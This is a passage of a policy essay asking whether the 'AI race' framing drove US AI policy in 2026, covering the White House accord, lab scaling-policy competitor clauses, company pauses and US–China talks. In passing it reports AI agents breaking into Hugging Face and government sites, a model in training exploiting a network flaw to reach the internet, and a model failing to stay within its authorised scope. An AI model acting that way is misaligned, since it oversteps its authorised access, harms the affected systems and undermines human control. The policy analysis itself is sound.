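His argument fits the executive branch better. In spring 2026, previews of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding flaws in software, alarmed officials. The administration then considered requiring government clearance before companies could release certain frontier models, which Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared to the approval of new drugs. The race framing evidently did not stop officials from considering mandatory review. But the order Trump issued at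 the start of June, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*), made the review voluntary. The White House had weakened the plan in about a month. Fear of slowing American companies is an obvious possible reason, and company lobbying and doubts about the president's legal powers are others.

### The White House accord

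The administration again chose a voluntary arrangement in September, after AI agents had broken into outside systems over the summer and several company heads had called for a slower pace. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four promises by the companies: controls on their models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. The one-page text contains no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the signatories added only that it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over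 time".

Earlier that day, Trump had promised never to stifle the technology, saying, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot" (Associated Press, *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). In January, Barr had told a hearing that the country was on the verge of losing. Politicians can argue for speed whether the United States is behind or far ahead, just as Kennedy's officials could defend the Minuteman force after the missile gap had vanished. If they reach the same conclusion either way, they probably did not base it on who leads.

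The accord would be easy to explain without the race. Biden also began with voluntary commitments from AI companies, in July and September 2023, although he favoured regulation and followed them with a binding reporting rule. A president can arrange such commitments quickly and without Congress, which has to pass a law. Republicans also generally dislike new regulation. Separately, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson warns that large companies may use safety as an argument for rules that keep out competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The FTC is investigating several AI companies under existing law.

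On 3 December officials and the companies set dates for carrying out the promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of December, and to aim for a first board review of compliance by the end of January 2027. Whether the companies meet these dates will be some evidence of how well the accord works, but little evidence of why it was voluntary.

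### Companies that promoted the race

If the framing persists because it is useful, the people who found it useful should have helped to spread it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that they did. The article draws on a paper, described there as forthcoming, that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. They trace how companies used the race framing to seek military contracts, lighter regulation and, in some cases, export controls.

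Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. His notes for the hearing also included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The Defense Department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

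This is good evidence that companies promoted the framing and gained from policies made under it, but weaker evidence that they caused those policies. Generals had their own reasons to want AI, and budgets can grow because of the war in Ukraine as well as advertising. The article also concedes that some advocates sincerely believe in the danger.

The corporate account doesn't explain the export controls well, because they hurt Nvidia. The article attributes the 2022 controls largely to officials who had worked on AI at research centres and an advisory commission, and who thought the first country to build artificial general intelligence might gain lasting dominance. Some of those centres received money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks that is also Transformer's main funder. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also argued for tighter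 controls. The industry was therefore divided, and ideas seem to have mattered at least as much as sales.

The article also cites Axios reporters who found in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. Officials who speak on background aren't named, so they have somewhat less reason to speak for show, though they still know that the reporter will publish what they say. The conversations make it less likely that the race was only a public excuse for Biden's team, but internal memos would be better evidence.

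Like the race framing, lobbying money does not fully explain the policy decisions. It helped to defeat the Gain AI Act in 2025, but the industry lost in the Senate on the moratorium and also lost in Connecticut. By the end of 2026, Nvidia was losing on chips. Lobbyists seem to do best when a decision is technical or a few people control it, as with one provision in a defence bill or one president's view of the H200.

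### What stayed open, and what may have closed

The race framing did not determine the direction of United States AI policy. Officials using that framing both restricted and allowed chip sales, introduced and then dropped reporting requirements for developers, and tried to override state laws that other politicians in their own party were writing. Trade, party politics, federalism, lobbying and a scandal each explain some of these decisions better than the framing does.

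The race framing may have ruled out accepting second place, or even parity, in exchange for safety. Hardly anyone with power over policy argued for this in the disputes over chips and preemption. Even the bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members launched in November 2026, promises to curb AI's dangers without sacrificing American leadership. Researchers outside government have drafted international agreements to halt work on superintelligence, and they openly acknowledge the loss of the American lead as a drawback. The administration agreed to talks with China in September but did not offer to give up that lead.

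The race framing has not stopped all politicians from proposing to slow AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on new data centres, which could have slowed American developers considerably. He defended it as a chance for democracy to catch up with the technology. The framing may only have stopped politicians from saying in public that the country should let China draw level.

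The absence of a proposal for an agreement that gives up the lead has two possible explanations. Members of Congress may privately favour one but fear the reaction, which would be rhetorical coercion, or almost none of them may want one. Confidential interviews could help show which is true, especially interviews with retired members and former staff, who have less to lose. Before mentioning China, an interviewer should ask which options an office considered and dropped, and then ask for the draft or email that shows when. If several offices had worked on such an agreement and dropped it as indefensible, the framing would have ruled out a real option. If nobody had wanted one, the next question would be why, and interviews might not answer it, because people who have heard for ten years that the country must lead may no longer be able to say what they would have thought otherwise.

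Archives could settle some of the narrower cases. For the 2022 controls, the most useful documents would be early drafts showing whether officials chose fixed performance limits before or after they adopted the aim of the largest possible lead. The public can begin to request Biden's presidential records in January 2030, though classified papers will take longer. For the moratorium, the best evidence would be the sponsors' private vote counts from June 2025, with the reasons wavering senators gave. Drafts of the June 2026 order, with agencies' comments, should show who removed mandatory review and what they said about China.

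The reasons for the H200 decision may be the first to become clear. From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena witnesses and documents, and they have promised to investigate the administration's dealings with Nvidia. If a memo from before the decision shows that officials used an analysis of Huawei's capacity to choose which chips to sell and how many, then a belief about the race shaped the sales. If the papers cover only tariffs, magnets and the government's share of the revenue, and Huawei first appears in the talking points, then officials used the race to justify a decision they had made for other reasons.

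## Company pauses and US–China talks in 2026

If nobody in a race can risk slowing down, AI companies can be expected to keep going as long as their rivals do, and the US and China can be expected to agree on little beyond general statements. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy that fits this prediction. But that summer Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work without any agreement that competitors would do the same.

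### Pausing only with a lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic promised to pause training any model that became as capable as one that needed stronger security, until that security was in place.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which now has an appendix of promises that depend on what competitors do. The promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

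| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none of them will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Strong evidence that all who have such a model, or soon will, can argue this strongly themselves | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
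| Neither | No promise to delay |

The last row covers what people usually mean by a race, in which a rival is close behind and its precautions are weak or unknown. This may be the most common case, because the other two require evidence about competitors that Anthropic admits it will often lack. In April the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and described that month's changes as mostly clarifications.

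The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the firmer promise because of a forecast about its competitors.

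However, the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote in the 2025 version let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. A reckless competitor could therefore release Anthropic from a pause under either version, but in 2025 the company had to invoke an exception to go ahead. Now it can do so unless it has a clear lead or careful rivals.

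*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports another reason for the change. Under the old rules, a model that crossed a threshold could trigger very costly precautions or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. This problem might have led the company to drop the promise even without competitors. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic tied what remained of the promise to its lead, a choice that competition explains much better.

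Anthropic also made it harder for itself to cite competitors as a reason to go ahead. If it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it partly justifies going ahead by citing the risks from other developers, it must publish a comparison with those developers and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the company, must both approve the report.

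OpenAI adopted its own competitor clause in April 2025, under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind set a looser condition in its February 2025 framework, saying that its adoption of the precautions might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

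OpenAI's clause depends on a competitor releasing a system, which outsiders can check. Anthropic's clause leaves more room for a framing to influence the decision, because it depends on whether the company believes it has a significant lead. If staff come to think of every competitor as close behind, they will rarely conclude that it does.

These clauses concern other developers in any country, so a rival in San Francisco can release Anthropic from its promise as easily as one in Hangzhou. The February policy is therefore good evidence that competition between companies shaped a decision, but weak evidence about the race with China.

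### Pausing alone

In July OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic then found that its models had breached outside systems during tests. Both companies stopped some of their work. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes OpenAI's August pauses in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, gives the length of a wider halt in September. Anthropic announced its pauses in a post on 31 August.

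| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | The riskier environments in which it trains models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, from September | 11 days |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Not released by 18 November |

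The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited the model as one the company had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI called this "pacing" the development and release of its models.

The incidents best explain the timing. On 20 September a model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI then halted work on its most capable models. Its repairs also match the failure. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has built a "control room" that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI would have had little reason to rebuild its research systems this way if it only wanted an excuse for a commercial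 delay.

OpenAI said it took its August measures partly because of the break-in and partly because it had found that Astra, a new model, might have reached a critical level of skill in cyberattacks. That finding was about OpenAI's own technology, so it doesn't suggest that the company had changed its mind about the competition either.

Legal exposure may have contributed to the pauses. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its safety practices matched emerging legal requirements, including a California law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI was already preparing for these requirements in May, so they can't alone explain why the pauses began in August. But they may have increased the legal risk from the incidents, because a company that carries on as before after its agents attack another firm will find it harder to defend itself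 to a regulator. Legal advice from early August would show whether OpenAI's leaders were considering this.

OpenAI paused even though it evidently still expected others to build similar systems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency" and of preparing for similar developments outside the company, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Amelia Glaese, a vice president, said that staff would have to wait "as long as it takes" for their training runs to meet the new requirements before proceeding. This suggests that a changed view of the race did not cause the pauses, since OpenAI's leaders would then have sounded less worried about rivals.

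At the end of July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus among AI developers that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". Within three weeks, OpenAI briefly paused on its own.

A short pause can make sense even in a close race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company faces a 5 percent chance of another serious break-in unless it repairs its containment, and that a break-in would do 40 units of damage. The expected loss is 2 units. If the repair takes two weeks, and the company loses at most 1 unit of ground for every two weeks of delay, it should pause whatever its rivals do. If the repair takes six months, the company could lose 13 units, and it would probably keep training unless its rivals stopped too. The pauses of 2026 therefore refute the claim that no company can stop alone, but only for stops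 lasting a few weeks.

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra may have been a larger sacrifice, since OpenAI postponed a planned release indefinitely. But it had begun releasing the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, so it still had a new model to sell. The American presidents who gave up weapons during the Cold War also kept a substitute each time.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures at launch, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The number soon passed 1,200. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

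The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi strongly endorsed the request and pointed out that it called for preparing to coordinate, not for changing the pace immediately.

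Politicians who say the country is in a race usually conclude that it should go faster. The signatories agreed that there was a race but concluded that those in it needed help to slow down. That conclusion makes sense whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios called it, or an assurance game. In an assurance game, they mainly need reliable information that the others have slowed down, while a prisoner's dilemma would also require someone to enforce the agreement.

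Signing the statement was easy for company leaders because it committed nobody to slow down. That makes it weaker evidence of restraint than the pauses, which used up time. But it shows that senior people at competing companies were willing to publicly describe the race as a problem, which makes it easier for others to do the same.

The statement appeared eight days after OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face, but the idea was older than the incidents. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and Marina Favaro, a researcher there, had already said that it would be good for the world to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The incidents may have persuaded more people of this view.

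Anthropic made that appeal while preparing to sell shares to the public. A company near the front may have a commercial reason to support a general slowdown, because its competitors would have less chance to overtake it. But a pause would also delay the new products its investors are paying for.

### The same rivalry and a slower pace

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to a summary by the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

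Amodei still takes the rivalry with China seriously, as his calls for tighter chip controls and democratic military superiority show. His views are compatible if the United States has a lead large enough to give up part of it. Suppose it is nine months ahead and develops AI at half speed for a year while China continues at full speed. The American lead falls to three months. If chip controls also slow China to three-quarters speed, the lead falls only to six months.

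Given these invented numbers, someone who wants to stay ahead of China can support a slower pace, and chip controls make slowing down less risky. The argument fails if the lead is only two months, if China's progress depends less on American chips than supporters of the controls assume, or if a small lead is not enough to protect the United States. People who share the race framing can therefore disagree about slowing down because they disagree about how large the lead is and what purpose it serves.

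In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had earlier raised a concern that did not depend on China, which was that AI moves much faster than politics. He compared the two to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* trying to rouse Treebeard, a wise tree so slow that he takes a day to say hello. Amodei was writing about how to make institutions act quickly enough, but slower AI development would also help close the gap.

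Critics objected that he was asking for too much. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. The pauses that summer partly support Zuckerberg's view, because they show that companies can stop briefly on their own. They are weaker evidence that a company would accept a long delay while its competitors continued.

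Donald Trump opposed any slowdown. In Shenzhen in November, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he called the United States the world leader in superintelligence, his preferred term for AI, and admitted that the technology had "some bad elements". He said his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". As in September, he rejected slowing down while claiming that the United States was ahead, although a large lead should make a slower pace easier to accept.

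In Shenzhen, Trump defended fast development by citing prosperity and the technology's potential, not the need to beat China. Those may have been his real reasons, but China's president, Xi Jinping, was chairing the meeting, and Trump had an obvious reason not to tell his host that the aim was to beat China.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks slowing down would not be enough and wants governments to be able to shut development down. If its forecast of disaster is right, a slower pace would only delay the disaster unless researchers used the time to learn how to control AI systems. Anthropic also unilaterally promised only the first of Amodei's three steps, and evaluators don't slow anyone down unless somebody acts on their findings. Evaluators may help coordination mainly by telling each company whether the others are keeping their promises, which companies in an assurance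 game need to know.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Abiri argues that the arms race framing also reduces international agreements on AI to toothless statements. In 2026, Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the Washington meeting, according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*, Trump signalled he did not want to slow AI, while Xi said AI should remain under human control and warned against treating the US–China relationship as a zero-sum contest.

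The two governments still reached agreements on AI and trade. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for messages about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* also lists a Board of Trade, a $30 billion framework for reducing tariffs and a longer trade truce among the results of the first two meetings.

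Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen, but the two sides described the result differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the account from Xinhua, which quoted Xi as saying that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Xi's quoted words do not mention the military, so they would do little to help hold China to the commitment Bessent described.

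Such a commitment would go further than Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a promise about how armies make decisions is very hard to check from outside, and neither account mentioned inspections.

| What they agreed | What had happened by 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Board of Trade (May) | First meeting, by video, on 13 November; a working group on agriculture to follow |
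| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Details still to be settled |
| AI dialogue (September) | Next exchange due by November |
| Humans involved in military decisions (November, in Bessent's account) | Announced that day |

Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian report, said that the two sides expected to settle the details of the incident channel within days. If they did, the channel would still be set up faster than the two governments' Board of Trade, which took about six months to hold its first meeting. Two months without a working channel is therefore weak evidence that the race framing was delaying it.

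The AI agreements were also less substantial than the tariff framework, which had a dollar figure attached. None of the AI items limited what either country's developers could build. Abiri's description therefore fits the results so far fairly well, although a working incident channel would be more than a statement. His explanation for those results is harder to establish.

Another possible explanation is that both governments started with the easier issues. George Chen, a consultant quoted by the Straits Times, said that agricultural trade was simpler than AI and chip controls, and that early results in agriculture could build trust. Limits on AI would also be harder to verify than soybean purchases. These difficulties would exist even without the arms race framing.

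Another explanation is that the Trump administration dislikes international rules in general. A year earlier, Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported that Washington had rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies. The leaders' declaration at that summit dropped the previous year's references to multilateralism and the World Trade Organization, and analysts thought the change reflected Washington's views. An administration that was also wary of international trade rules did not need the AI race as a reason to oppose international AI rules.

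Xi has been much friendlier to global rules, but China could gain from them. At the 2025 summit he promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials said could be based in Shanghai, and in 2026 he proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. A country that is behind benefits when others share their technology and when rules restrain the country ahead, so his speeches are weak evidence that China would accept limits on its own developers.

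A race may make agreements like the incident channel more attractive, because countries that fear each other have more need of them. OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government portal and several US government websites. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese military network, Beijing might take it for an attack, and a working channel would let Washington explain quickly that it was an accident. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and it did not limit any weapons. They signed the partial test ban less than two months later, though the hotline did not necessarily help bring it about.

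The United States and China kept competing while they held talks in Shenzhen. In the interview where he described the agreement on military decisions, Bessent also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The AI dialogue would be an obvious place to discuss the pacing tools that the companies' employees had requested, but Trump's promise not to allow anything that controls AI leaves his negotiators little room to do so. If Bessent's account is right, Trump was willing to limit how armies use AI but still refused to limit how fast companies develop it.
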